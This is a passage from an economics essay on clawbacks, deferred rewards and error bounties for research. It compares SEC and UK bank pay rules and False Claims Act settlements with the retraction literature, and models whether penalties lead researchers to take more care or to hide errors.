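Putting a larger sum at stake is cheaper, because the sponsor can then rely on weaker evidence and pay earlier. Inderst and Opp reach the same conclusion for all cases where evidence accumulates quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Splitting the payment makes sense if important evidence arrives late, such as the results of a large replication project due in year six. An early payment can then keep the researcher in the job, while a later one depends on the replication.

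Hoffmann and colleagues find that a contract for workers who dislike risk should pay out on more occasions, with a performance hurdle that rises over time. A researcher who depends on the money for living expenses would presumably prefer a contract like this to one large payment after four years.

These results concern an employer that chooses its own contract. A rule that makes every employer defer pay can do harm, according to Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*. In their model of banking, moderate mandatory deferral reliably improves risk management only if managers have good enough outside options, and very long mandatory deferral always worsens it. *Regulating deferred incentive pay* considers workers who have both a task with immediate results, such as winning business, and a duty of diligence that the employer can judge only later. Mandatory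 deferral can make them more or less diligent, depending on how important the immediate task is. A university that wants many papers quickly would face the same conflict if a funder told it to defer rewards for careful work.

Employers can also redesign pay to cancel out the effect of a clawback rule. Tanaka and Thanassoulis (2017) argue that a bank subject to clawback could pay nothing for mediocre results and a lot for excellent ones, which would encourage bankers to take risks again. A university could do something similar by rewarding only papers in the most famous journals. The reward for a striking result might then outweigh the risk of losing it later.

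### What the producer can afford to lose

If checkers find only 30% of serious errors during the holding period, a producer would have to lose 22,222 when an error is found for care to be worthwhile. The sponsor can withhold or reclaim only the 10,000 reward, so the other 12,222 would have to come from the producer's own money, and many producers don't have that much.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses what happens when people can't pay for the harm they cause. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they can't lose more than they own, so raising the nominal penalty further has no effect on them. In his model, people with very few assets take no care, and above that level, people with more assets take more care.

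Most of the remedies Shavell considers have a counterpart in research. The sponsor could accept only producers who own at least 22,222. But a careful producer's expected loss is 333 (5% × 30% × 22,222), which many people could afford without owning 22,222. Shavell makes this objection to minimum-asset rules in general, and *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) repeats the warning that they may exclude people with few assets from activities they should take part in. In research, the rule would exclude most doctoral students.

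Compulsory insurance would let them take part. A fair premium would be 333 for a careful producer and 1,333 for a careless one, so the 1,000 saved by being careful would exactly cover the cost of care. This works only if the insurer can tell which producers are careful. Otherwise everyone pays the same premium, the insurer covers the whole loss, and nobody has a financial reason to take care. Compulsory insurance would then be worse than letting producers risk the 10,000 they have.

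A more practical remedy is to make the university or laboratory liable, since it can afford to lose 22,222 and can require a second person to rerun the analysis before a paper goes out. Shavell makes the same argument for holding employers responsible for accidents their employees cause, provided the employers can control what the employees do. The sponsor could also replace penalties with required precautions, such as sharing the code or running an AI check before release. This helps with known types of error, but only if the sponsor knows which precautions work.

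### Losing the reward for any error, or only for carelessness

So far the producer has lost the reward for any serious error, even after taking every reasonable precaution. Lawyers call this *strict liability*. Under a *negligence* rule, the producer loses the reward only if the adjudicator also finds that the work was careless.

Negligence rules have an important advantage when producers have little to lose. Under strict liability, care lowers the chance of a penalty from 20% to 5% (before allowing for errors nobody finds). Under a negligence rule that works perfectly, it lowers the chance to zero. Care is then worthwhile if

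**0.20 × d × L ≥ 1,000,**

so the discovery probability multiplied by the loss has to be only 5,000 instead of 6,667. If the producer can lose 10,000, checkers need to find half of all serious errors, not two thirds. At a discovery probability of 30%, the necessary loss falls from 22,222 to 16,667. Deferral alone can now succeed as well. Its best deterrent value was 5,350, and a holding period of a little over five years is enough to reach 5,000.

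Shavell reaches the same conclusion about accidents, though he assumes care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the opposite when care costs money. One difference is that a producer who has spent 1,000 on care has 1,000 less for a clawback to take. If the reward is all the producer owns, this lowers the discovery probability needed under strict liability from 67% to 65%, still well above the 50% needed under a negligence rule. Deferral avoids the problem because a producer can't spend money the sponsor is still holding.

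The weakness of a negligence rule is that someone has to judge whether the producer was careful. Suppose the adjudicator blames 80% of careless producers whose errors surface, but also 10% of careful ones. Before allowing for undiscovered errors, the chance of a penalty is then 16% for careless producers and 0.5% for careful ones. The difference is 15.5 percentage points, only slightly more than the 15 points under strict liability, which needs no such judgement. If the adjudicator blames only 70% of the careless producers, strict liability is the stronger deterrent.

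It also becomes harder over time to judge whether a producer was careful. ERROR found that authors lose their data, so after an eight-year holding period an adjudicator may have nothing to examine. The sponsor can reduce this problem by listing the required precautions in advance and collecting evidence of them when the producer submits the work. A producer could still follow the list without thinking, so the adjudicator would sometimes excuse careless work.

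Strict liability is harsh on honest mistakes. If it persuades every producer to take care, then everyone who loses a reward was careful but unlucky. At a discovery probability of 80%, the average loss is only 400 per producer, but 4% of producers lose 10,000 each and the rest lose nothing. Dickens et al.'s point about morale applies strongly here, because co-workers would see the sponsor punish people for mistakes they might easily have made themselves.

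Strict liability also discourages difficult work. Suppose an unfamiliar method has a 15% chance of a serious error even with care, and a routine one has a 5% chance. At a discovery probability of 80% and a loss of 10,000, the new method costs the producer an extra 800 on average. In Shavell's model this is an advantage, because people who run a dangerous business should weigh the harm it does even when they are careful. But a factory owner keeps most of the profit from taking a risk, while most of the benefit of a new scientific method goes to other people. Researchers who bear the full cost of errors will therefore try too few new methods, unless the sponsor also pays more for difficult work.

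Early-career researchers would suffer most under strict liability. They have little savings, often need the money soon, and may have only one or two papers across which to spread the risk of a bad result. At a 15% discount rate, 10,000 deferred for 5.5 years is worth about 4,400 today, and at 5% it is worth about 7,600. Deferring their prizes or bonuses is therefore much safer than deferring their salaries, and their institution could carry the larger risk.

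Taking back rewards only for fraud would protect everyone who makes an honest mistake, but it would leave carelessness unpunished, so it wouldn't help with most of the errors that bounties are meant to find. A negligence rule with a short list of precautions seems the best compromise for individual researchers. Strict liability is easier to defend for a large laboratory, which produces enough papers for good and bad luck to average out.

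### Why a bounty and deferral work better together

Deferring a reward without offering a bounty relies on errors surfacing by themselves, which takes too long in the strict-liability example. A bounty can help errors surface sooner, but without deferral, a bounty like ERROR's leaves the producer with little to lose.

Faster discovery also makes deferral cheaper. The better of the two contracts for a producer with other offers paid about 14,150 after 4.4 years. If a bounty doubles the discovery rate, the same amount of evidence arrives in 2.2 years, and a payment of about 12,660 is enough. The sponsor's cost per output, in today's money, falls from about 12,020 to 11,500.

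The bounty has to cost less than that saving. When producers take care, checkers find a serious error within 2.2 years in about 3% of outputs. Human checkers need a bounty of 15,000 to keep checking careful work, which costs the sponsor about 440 per output. That leaves 80 per output for judging reports, or about 2,700 per confirmed error. This would cover the cost of judging if 15% of reports were valid, as at curl in spring 2026, but not if only 5% were. If AI checks cost 10 each, a bounty of 300 costs the sponsor only about 9 per output, and most of the saving remains.

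It is uncertain whether a bounty can double the rate at which errors are found. Google received few extra bugs overall when it raised its rewards, but research has had very little paid checking, so introducing a bounty might have a larger effect than raising an existing one. The discovery rate could also fall again later, because checkers who earn their living from bounties tend to leave when penalties make errors rarer.

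A sponsor that wants more certainty can pay for a check as soon as the work is finished. If one check finds 80% of serious errors within six months, a reward of 10,000 deferred until then has a deterrent value of about 7,800, well above the 6,667 needed. The check costs 600. Even a patient producer would probably prefer this to an eight-year wait, and the sponsor could hold back a smaller part of the reward for longer in case the check missed something.

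## What happened when rewards were taken back

Many employers and funders can already reclaim a reward. The clearest examples are listed companies and banks, which pay bonuses on results that may turn out to be wrong, and the US government, which can reclaim grant money that a university won with false data.

### Executive bonuses in the United States

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, issued *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* in 2022 to carry out an instruction Congress gave in 2010, after the financial crisis. Its Rule 10D-1 requires stock exchanges to make every listed company have a written policy for recovering executives' bonuses when the company has to correct its accounts.

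Two kinds of restatement trigger a clawback. In a "Big R" restatement, the company reissues old accounts because they contained a material error. In a "little r" restatement, the old error was too small to matter at the time but would distort the current year's accounts if the company left it alone or corrected it all at once. An error too small to matter in either year doesn't trigger a clawback, as Akin Gump's *SEC Adopts Final Clawback Rules* explains. SEC staff thought that including the smaller restatements would give managers less reason to pass off a large error as a small one, according to Mondaq's *SEC adopts final rules on compensation clawbacks*. Similarly, if a research funder reclaimed money only after a retraction, authors would press journals to publish a correction instead.

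The company must review bonuses from the three completed financial years before it had to restate. It recovers only the difference between the bonus an executive received and the smaller bonus the corrected figures would have produced (National Law Review's *SEC adopts long awaited clawback rules*). Suppose an executive's bonus is 2% of profit, and the company corrects its reported profit from $100 million to $80 million. The bonus should have been $1.6 million instead of $2 million, so the executive returns $400,000.

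Fault is irrelevant. In a passage that Cooley PubCo's *SEC adopts clawback rules* (2022) quotes, the SEC accepts that some officers will lose money over errors in which they played no direct part. This is strict liability with a light penalty, and it is fairly kind to honest people, who end up with roughly the pay they would have earned if the accounts had been right. (The calculation is before tax, so they may have to return more than they kept.)

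The same feature makes the rule weak against deliberate misreporting. If an executive inflates profit on purpose to gain $400,000, and the company has a 30% chance of restating in time, the executive repays $120,000 on average. The rest of the deterrent has to come from dismissal, fines or prosecution.

Research funders would also find it hard to copy the calculation. A company can recompute a bonus from a formula, but nobody can say how large a grant a researcher would have won with the correct result. A funder would probably have to set fixed amounts in advance for different kinds of error.

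### Bank bonuses in the United Kingdom

UK banks have to use both deferral and clawback in paying "material risk takers", meaning staff whose decisions could seriously harm the bank. The rules come from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Its *Remuneration* (2025) calls a cut to deferred pay "malus", to distinguish it from clawback.

| | Minimum deferral | Minimum clawback period |
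|---|---|---|
| Senior managers | 4 years | 7 years, extendable to 10 |
| Other material risk takers | 4 years | 7 years |
| Material risk takers with total pay up to £660,000, of which no more than 33% is bonus | None | 5 years, or 1 year if the bank doesn't defer the bonus |

Until October 2025, some senior managers at UK banks had to wait seven years for their deferred pay. Regulators first proposed cutting the wait to five years, then settled on four, partly to help the banks compete for staff. Banks must defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of the rest, which comes to £468,000 of a £1 million bonus.

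The evidence for a four-year period is in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Remuneration Reform* (2025). The authority measured the time between bankers' decisions and the discovery of bad outcomes. Banks or regulators had discovered 70% of the outcomes within four years but fewer than half within three, the period that one respondent wanted. Like figures on retractions, these include only problems that somebody eventually found.

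The new rules also let banks pay senior managers' deferred bonuses in instalments from the start. If the £468,000 is paid in four equal annual instalments, the bank holds only £117,000 in the fourth year. It can compensate by cutting a later bonus if the person still works there, and it should freeze payments during an investigation. To recover anything more, it has to rely on clawback.

The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to consider cutting the pay of both the people directly to blame for a failure and the managers who should have known about it. But according to its *Remuneration reform* (2024), in 80% of the cases in which a bank cut some employees' deferred pay, no senior manager lost anything. Some of those failures may have involved only junior staff, but the authority found little evidence that banks consistently held managers responsible, and it has now made its expectation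 a formal rule. A laboratory that penalised only the person who wrote the faulty code would have the same problem, because the senior author usually decides how thoroughly the code is checked.

Repayments seem to be rare. WTW's *Malus and clawback* (2024) recounts a 2018 complaint by the Investment Association, which represents UK fund managers, that companies typically allowed malus and clawback only for gross misconduct or misstated results. These were hard to prove, so companies rarely used the powers. An earlier survey of 63 financial firms by the consultancy Mercer, conducted when clawbacks were still new, found few cases of firms recovering pay they had already handed over. A Mercer consultant said in cpjobs' *Pay clawbacks starting to bite* that local labour laws often make recovery difficult.

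Few repayments could mean that the threat works or that nobody takes it seriously. UK regulators concluded from their own reviews that the pay rules were largely working as intended, but they based this on how banks apply the rules, not on a measured fall in misconduct. Under the US rule, even a fall in restatements would be ambiguous, because executives can make profits look better in ways that never lead to a restatement.

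### Grant money under the False Claims Act

The US government's main tool for reclaiming research money is the False Claims Act, a general law against cheating the government. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. The complaint stays sealed while the Justice Department investigates. The department can then take over the case or leave it to the person who sued.

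This is an error bounty paid from the money clawed back, so nobody needs to raise a prize fund. It gives the finder a reason to look and puts the institution's money at risk. But the law applies only to false claims that the recipient made knowingly or recklessly, so an honest spreadsheet mistake wouldn't qualify.

| | Duke University | Dana-Farber Cancer Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | $112.5 million, March 2019 | $15 million, December 2025 |
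| Grants involved | 30 | 10 |
| Finder | Joseph Thomas, a former employee | Sholto David, an outsider |
| Finder's share | $33.75 million (30%) | $2.625 million (17.5%) |
| From lawsuit to settlement | 4 to 5 years | 20 months |
| From the disputed work to settlement | Up to 13 years | 5 to nearly 12 years |

The US government alleged that a Duke technician had falsified results from research on mice, and that the university had used them in grant applications and reports from 2006 onwards (US Department of Justice, *Duke University Agrees to Pay U.S. $112.5 Million to Settle False Claims*). Duke maintains that it discovered possible misconduct in 2013, after firing a researcher for embezzlement (Health Data Management, *Duke to pay $112.5M in False Claims Act settlement with DOJ*).

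Thomas sued in 2014 or 2015 (reports differ) and pursued the case himself. His suit covered 60 grant applications worth about $200 million, and Duke risked having to pay up to three times that amount (The Scientist's *Duke to settle case of alleged fake data used to win grants*). Duke settled for less than a fifth of that maximum.

David needed no inside knowledge to find duplicated and altered images in papers from Dana-Farber, a cancer centre in Boston. He published a blog post about them in January 2024 and sued in April. The 15 studies at issue had come out between 2014 and 2020, according to Cancer Health's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute to pay $15 million settlement over flawed studies*, so the images had been public for three to ten years. The lawsuit was settled in less than two years, though lawyers who spoke to Retraction Watch for *Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation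 for $15 million* (2025) said such cases usually take at least three.

Dana-Farber admitted that research funded by six grants had led to 14 papers with misrepresented or duplicated images and data, and that a supervising researcher had failed to oversee the work properly. Another researcher had won four grants with applications that discussed a paper without disclosing its faulty images (US Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations*). The supervision failure is close to the negligence covered by the rule in the previous section. David's lawyer, Eugenie Reich, described the problem at Dana-Farber as a repeated failure to supervise that produced flawed data, rather than as fraud. Neither settlement involved a finding of liability.

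David's share comes to $175,000 for each of the 15 papers, before he splits it with his lawyers, while ERROR pays a checker at most 3,500 francs. But hardly anyone who finds a bad image can expect a sum like David's. *The British lawyer using US courts to fight research fraud* (Grove, 2026) reports that Reich had to tell David he could sue, and that he would have received nothing as a mere witness in a government case. Since the settlement, more whistleblowers have contacted Reich than she can represent. She estimates that six to twelve other lawyers are now interested in this work, compared with about one in 2023. They will presumably prefer cases with large grants and rich defendants.

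These sums are large enough to matter to an institution, but whether they deter bad research depends on how often it is caught. Dana-Farber paid $15 million, of which more than $8.5 million was restitution, so it paid at most about 1.8 times what the government was recovering. An institution that gained $8.5 million from bad research and had to pay $15 million if caught would lose money on average only if the chance of being caught was above 57%. If it had to repay triple the amount, that threshold would fall to one third. Institutions spend most of a grant on the research and gain much less than the full amount, so a lower chance may be enough to deter them.

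In both cases the institution paid, and the Justice Department announced no repayments by individual researchers. This fits Shavell's argument for making employers liable, since a technician could never repay $112.5 million. But if the money comes out of research budgets, colleagues who did nothing wrong may still bear part of the cost.

Paying the finder a share of the recovery also has drawbacks. At 17.5%, a finder earns $175,000 from a $1 million case and $1.75 million from a $10 million case, so someone who notices fraud early could gain by letting it grow. The main risk of waiting is that someone else sues first. Sealing the complaint can also keep scientists from learning about the alleged fraud, although David had already published his allegations. Defendants have begun to challenge the law's rewards for whistleblowers in court, so future finders can't be sure of getting paid.

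### A federal bounty for research fraud

Chris Said's *Bounty Hunters for Science* (2025) proposes that US research funders set up their own bounty programmes. His model is the SEC's programme for financial whistleblowers, which pays them 10 to 30% of the fines the government imposes. He wants the Office of Research Integrity, which handles misconduct in research funded by the US health department, to run a similar scheme.

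Said's evidence comes from two cases in Alzheimer's research. People working for short sellers, who profit when a company's share price falls, helped uncover doctored images in influential papers, one of which had about 2,300 citations. Short sellers will pay for this work only when there is a company to bet against, so Said wants public money to pay for it in other cases.

The bounty would vary with the field and the finder. Said would pay most to people with a lot to lose, such as students who report their own supervisor and may then need that supervisor's recommendation to get a job. He would add at least $1 million to the office's annual budget of about $15 million, to pay for the bounties and at least one full-time employee.

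A budget of $1 million a year probably isn't enough. If the employee costs $200,000 a year, $800,000 remains for bounties, less than a third of what David received. If a student who reports a supervisor gives up a 50% chance of an academic post worth $250,000, the bounty has to be $125,000 just to make up for this, and the budget would cover about six a year. A share of fines could support larger awards, but only in cases that end in a fine, and the finder would earn more for fraud in an expensive project than for a more important problem in a cheap one.

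Said answers one objection, that science works best when people seek the truth for its own sake, by saying that scientists already respond to incentives, some of which reward the wrong things. False accusations are a bigger problem. An allegation of fraud can damage someone's career before anyone has judged it, and one extra employee couldn't investigate many. Said's scheme would need a deposit or some other cost for careless accusations, low enough for a student to afford.

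### Lost reputation as a clawback

Most researchers will never be sued over a grant, but they can lose their reputation. This loss works like an informal clawback, because colleagues withdraw some of the credit they gave earlier.

Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, tracked citations to authors' earlier papers after one of their papers was retracted. Compared with closely matched papers by other authors, the earlier papers lost an average of 6.9% of their citations a year. The loss extended to papers up to a decade old.

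*The career effects of scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) found a drop of similar size. It compared academic scientists who had a retraction with similar scientists who had none, and citations to the first group's earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10%. Readers seem to have concluded that the older work was worse than they had thought. Eminent scientists suffered a larger drop than less prominent ones when the retraction involved fraud or misconduct, but the study found no such difference after honest mistakes.

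A tenured professor could withstand a 10% drop, but junior researchers seem to fare worse. In *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2025) linked records of retractions to authors' later publications. Authors often stopped publishing after a retraction, especially if they had little experience or the case attracted wide attention. Those who continued had more collaborations than similar authors without a retraction. Some of those who stopped may already have been leaving research, and so had less reason to fight a retraction. Even so, the loss in this pattern falls on individual researchers, whereas in the grant cases the institution absorbed it.

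These penalties also apply only after a retraction, and by the rough estimate in the first section, journals retract about one in twenty of the papers that deserve it. If a retraction reduces citations to an author's earlier work by 10%, publishing a paper that deserves retraction reduces them by about 0.5% on average. The loss of reputation may be severe when errors are discovered, particularly for beginners, but may do little to deter hidden errors.

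### Authors who report their own errors

Lu and colleagues found that authors who reported the error themselves escaped the penalty, and their earlier papers lost no citations. This may be partly because people who come forward are more likely to have made honest mistakes, and colleagues may already have trusted them. A researcher who confessed to inventing data couldn't expect the same treatment.

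A formal clawback can easily remove this advantage. Suppose a producer has received a reward of 10,000 and then finds a serious error that nobody else has noticed. A checker has a 30% chance of finding it before the holding period ends. If the sponsor takes back the full reward whether the error is discovered or reported, staying silent costs the producer 3,000 on average and reporting costs 10,000, so silence is cheaper unless discovery is certain. To make reporting cheaper, the sponsor has to reclaim less than 3,000 from producers who report themselves, and less still when checkers are scarce.

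The Justice Department does something like this for institutions. It gave Dana-Farber credit for cooperating, which included volunteering further relevant allegations of misconduct. A research funder could publish a fixed discount, so that researchers who find a mistake know what reporting it will cost them. The discount should end once a checker has told the author about the error, because otherwise authors would wait to be contacted before reporting it.

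A sponsor could also pay researchers to report their own errors. The Ctrl-Z Award honours scientists who find a substantial error in their own published work and act to correct the record. The Center for Scientific Integrity (2026), the charity behind the news site Retraction Watch, announced the first winners in August 2026. Each winning person or team receives $2,500, junior and senior researchers have separate categories, and nobody can nominate themselves (Retraction Watch's *The Ctrl-Z Award*).

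The junior winner, Alyssa Smith, was in the last year of her doctorate and looking for a job when she found a small mathematical mistake in a paper published six months earlier. While correcting it, she discovered a fatal error in the code that had collected the data. A new analysis supported the original findings, but the changes were so extensive that the paper had to be retracted. Smith is now an assistant professor, and a new version of the paper is under review.

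Kate Laskowski, the senior winner, had relied on data from a collaborator. In 2019, shortly after she joined the University of California, Davis, someone alerted her to suspicious duplicate values in one of his datasets. She investigated and eventually retracted all three papers they had written together. Her work led others to examine his papers, and journals retracted 19 of them. Laskowski had thought the retractions might end her career, but her colleagues supported her.

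According to the Center for Scientific Integrity's *Announcing ‘The Ctrl-Z Award’ to honor researchers who correct the scientific record*, people who correct their own work typically don't damage their reputation. The two winners are weak evidence for this, since colleagues are less likely to nominate researchers whose careers collapsed after a retraction. The money also can't have much influence on anyone's decision, because a 1% chance of winning the $2,500 prize is worth only $25 on average.

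The publicity could do more, because authors decide whether to report an error based on the penalty they expect. Smith said that her first instinct was to tell as few people as possible, and that she often wished she could talk to someone who had retracted their own paper. If most authors expect a much harsher penalty than they would actually face, examples like hers could persuade some of them to come forward at almost no cost to a funder.

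## Do producers take more care or hide errors better?

A researcher who would lose money if someone found an error in their work can respond by making fewer errors or by making them harder to find. Both responses reduce the number of confirmed errors, but only the first improves the research.

### Two ways to keep a clean record

Economists treat this as the problem of a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with teachers. A school that pays by test results will get more teaching of the basic skills in the test, but perhaps less curiosity and creative thinking. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best rate of pay for the measured task in their model comes down to

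**B₁ − s × B₂,**

where B₁ is the value to the employer of an extra hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of an hour on the unmeasured one, and s is the time that each extra measured hour takes away from the unmeasured task. Suppose an hour on basic skills is worth 10, an hour of creative teaching is worth 8, and each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour of creative teaching. The school should then pay 6 an hour for basic skills instead of 10. If an hour displaces a full hour that is also worth 10, the school should pay a fixed wage and ignore the test results.

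A research sponsor can't see how much care a producer takes. It sees only whether a checker has found an error, and hiding errors improves that record just as care does. Similarly, in 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that when workers can manipulate how they are measured, the employer should set incentives that balance the waste from manipulation against the gain in real work.

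In the running example, suppose the sponsor has every output checked, and a producer can spend 300 to hide errors, perhaps by removing the code that cleaned the data. This cuts the chance that a check finds an existing error from 80% to 30%.

| Producer's choice | Expected cost if the loss is 10,000 | Expected cost if the loss is 20,000 | Outputs with an error that checkers find | Outputs with an error nobody finds |
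|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,600 | 3,200 | 16% | 4% |
| Care | 1,400 | 1,800 | 4% | 1% |
| Concealment | 900 | 1,500 | 6% | 14% |
| Both | 1,450 | 1,600 | 1.5% | 3.5% |

When producers could not hide errors, a loss of 10,000 was enough to make care worthwhile. Once they can, concealment costs them 500 less than care, and it remains the cheapest choice if the loss doubles to 20,000. If the loss exceeds 22,222, producers both take care and conceal. In this example, no loss is large enough to make care alone the cheapest choice.

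The penalty can even do harm. If producers had nothing to lose, they would be careless but open, and 4% of outputs would contain an error that nobody found. With 10,000 at stake, 14% would. The sponsor might not notice, because the share of outputs with a confirmed error would fall from 16% to 6%, close to the 4% that real care would produce. The falling error counts that Gehrunger reported in mathematics papers could likewise reflect better hiding rather than more care.

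Hiding errors also drives away checkers who depend on bounties. To break even when all producers are careless, a checker needs a bounty of 3,750 if errors are visible, but 10,000 if producers hide them.

Raising the penalty is therefore the wrong way to encourage care. If concealment cost more than 800 instead of 300, care would again be the cheapest choice at the original loss of 10,000. Care would also be cheapest if checkers could still find at least 55% of the errors that producers tried to hide. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's general point that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by making the alternatives less attractive. They expect employers to rely more on restrictions when performance is hard to measure.

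### How researchers can hide errors

An author can make an error harder to find without lying, by leaving something out, and may have an innocent reason for doing so.

| Form | Why checkers find less | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding data or code | They can't rerun the analysis | Very common, but its link to errors is disputed |
| Describing methods vaguely | They can't tell what the author should have done | All seven errors that every AI reviewer missed in Litvak's test were omissions |
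| Making weaker or untestable claims | No result clearly contradicts the claim | Indirect, from companies that adopted clawbacks |
| Choosing topics few people can check | Qualified checkers are scarce | ERROR struggles to find checkers, but this doesn't show that authors choose topics to avoid them |
| Refusing consent | The check never starts | Authors agreed to a review for only 13% of the papers ERROR had selected |

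The best evidence concerns data sharing. Many authors promise to share their data on request, which takes only one sentence to write. For *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) requested the data behind 1,792 papers whose authors had made this promise. About 14% of the authors replied, and about 7% sent the data. *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* reports only slightly better results. Of 38 researchers who had indicated that their data were available, 16 replied to an email and six sent data.

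Promises to share data on request are still common. *Data-sharing practices in publications funded by the Canadian Institutes of Health Research* examined 361 papers from 2020 to 2023 and found that 13% offered data "upon request" and 14% "upon reasonable request".

Authors might withhold data because they are hiding errors. In *Willingness to Share Research Data*, Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar (2011) looked for a connection between withheld data and errors in 49 psychology papers. Members of the team had asked for the data behind these papers in 2005, and 21 of the 49 authors had sent some. Since the team didn't have all the data, they looked for errors in the papers themselves by recalculating 1,148 p-values from other figures printed beside them. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect.

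The papers with withheld data contained about half of these results but 36 of the 49 inconsistent ones. In seven papers, at least one result reported as statistically significant turned out not to be, and all seven were papers with withheld data.

The reported link between withheld data and statistical errors hasn't held up well. Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2023), in *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, reproduced the original calculations and then repeated the test on 286 papers from 2012. They found errors that changed whether a result was statistically significant in 7 of the 108 papers with shared data (6.5%) and 14 of the 178 without (7.9%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. For inconsistencies of any size, only seven of 96 versions of the analysis gave a statistically significant link with withheld data.

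The replication used papers from different journals, and Claesen's team extracted the figures with software. When other researchers tried the software on the original 49 papers, it picked up only about two thirds of the results that Wicherts's team had found by hand. Still, the newer sample is almost six times as large, so the original link now looks doubtful.

Even a strong link between withholding data and making errors wouldn't show that authors were hiding anything, because, as Wicherts and colleagues point out, careful researchers may both keep better files and make fewer mistakes. Of the 28 authors who sent no data, 13 never replied, 12 promised data that hadn't arrived six years later, and three said they had lost the data or had no time to prepare them. Authors who feared exposure and authors with disorganized files would respond in much the same ways.

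The weak association in the newer study doesn't show that withheld data are sound, either. Both teams counted errors that any reader could have found in the printed paper, and these may be a poor guide to errors in files that nobody else has seen. The researchers whose papers were checked also faced no bounty or clawback, so neither study can show how they would have reacted to one.

### What companies did after adopting clawbacks

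The closest direct test comes from company accounts. Before the SEC made clawback policies compulsory, many US companies adopted them voluntarily. *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015) compares how 236 of these companies and 236 similar companies that hadn't adopted a policy changed after adoption, using 3,556 annual observations from 2000 to 2009.

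Managers can inflate profits in two ways. One is to manipulate *accruals*, the accounting estimates that make profit differ from cash flow, for example by understating how many customers will fail to pay. The other is to change the business itself, for example by cutting research or advertising to make this year's profit look better. Auditors and regulators may object to manipulated accruals and force the company to correct its accounts, which can trigger a clawback, but they are unlikely to object to changes in the business, even if those changes hurt the company later.

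| Change after adoption, compared with similar companies | Share of company assets | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Accruals that raise profits | −2.0% | 0.019 |
| Manipulation of real operations | +3.8% | 0.001 |
| Total manipulation | +2.6% | 0.064 |

The total also includes accruals that lower profits, so it isn't the sum of the other two rows. About 58% of the companies with clawbacks shifted manipulation from accruals to real operations, compared with 30% of the others. When Chan and colleagues allowed for differences in executive pay, the p-value for the total rose to 0.117, so it is safer to conclude that total manipulation didn't fall than that it rose.

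The shift was concentrated in fast-growing companies and in those whose shareholders trade frequently, where managers are under more pressure to meet short-term targets. By analogy, researchers who urgently need a publication to get their next job might be the most likely to look for a way round a clawback.

These companies chose to adopt clawbacks, so they may have differed from the others in ways the matching missed. Chan and colleagues calculated that a hidden difference would need to change the odds of adoption more than fourfold to explain the shift. The measure of real manipulation is also imperfect, because it counts unusually low spending and cash flow, and a company can have good reasons for both. But companies that scored higher on it after adoption had a brief rise in profitability that disappeared within three years, which fits manipulation better than sensible savings.

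Other work supports the same explanation. Chan and colleagues cite a study by Cohen, Dey and Lys that found a similar shift after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened US accounting rules. They also cite a model by Ewert and Wagenhofer, which suggests that one reason is that managers gain more from inflating profits by a method auditors won't challenge when investors trust reported profits more. Similarly, a certificate that a paper had passed an error check would make it more tempting to get a bad paper through. In the model of *Clawbacks and Earnings Management*, stronger clawbacks can even lead a manager to start manipulating profits when it wasn't worthwhile under weak ones.

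The comparison with research is imperfect, because a manager who cuts the company's research budget is replacing a risky kind of manipulation with one that the clawback doesn't cover, not hiding an accounting error. The nearest equivalent in research would be an author who stops overstating precise results and starts making claims too vague to refute. Chan's study is therefore better evidence for a shift towards vague claims than for a rise in withheld data.

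### Evidence that checking makes people more careful

Clawbacks seem to have reduced the errors they targeted. Chan and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that companies misstated their accounts less often after adopting clawbacks (one of these studies was their own). Investors also responded more strongly to reported profits. Managers took more care by improving the internal controls that catch mistakes.

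Another finance researcher, David Denis, suggested a different explanation for the fall in misstatements. Managers may be reluctant to disclose errors that would cost them their bonuses, and auditors may check less carefully once a company has a clawback policy. Audit fees fell after companies adopted these policies, which fits his suggestion but could also mean that the accounts were easier to audit. Both effects may be real, since a company can improve its controls and still not disclose the errors that remain.

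Studies of open data test the effect of exposing errors without a financial penalty. Claesen and colleagues summarise three that Nuijten and her co-authors published in 2017. In one, a journal that required open data had fewer inconsistent p-values than a journal that merely recommended it, but no fewer errors that changed whether a result was statistically significant. The other two found no effect of journal policy. In all three, papers with available data had about as many inconsistencies as papers without.

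This suggests that openness alone does little to make authors more careful. But it is a weak test of what a bounty would do, because authors who post their data have little reason to expect anyone to reanalyse the data.

In a comment under *The ERROR project*, one of ERROR's organisers wrote that authors might well give up their "amateur software development standards" if they expected others to find and correct their mistakes. Another commenter thought the programme might encourage people to provide their data. Both effects are plausible, especially since ERROR barely penalises authors, but neither comment is evidence for them.

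Penalties probably lead researchers both to take more care and to hide errors, in proportions that depend on which is easier. A funder could measure this by assigning a clawback to a random half of its grants, then auditing outputs from both halves with full access to the files. If the clawback made researchers more careful, the audits would find fewer errors in that half. If it led them to hide errors instead, ordinary checks would find fewer errors in that half but the audits wouldn't.

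### Making concealment expensive

The simplest remedy is to make part of the reward depend on sharing complete data and code. In the running example, concealment costs the producer 300 and has to cost more than 800, so a payment of just over 500 for sharing would be enough. The sponsor could set this aside from the existing 10,000, as long as the producer still loses the whole 10,000 when a checker finds a serious error.

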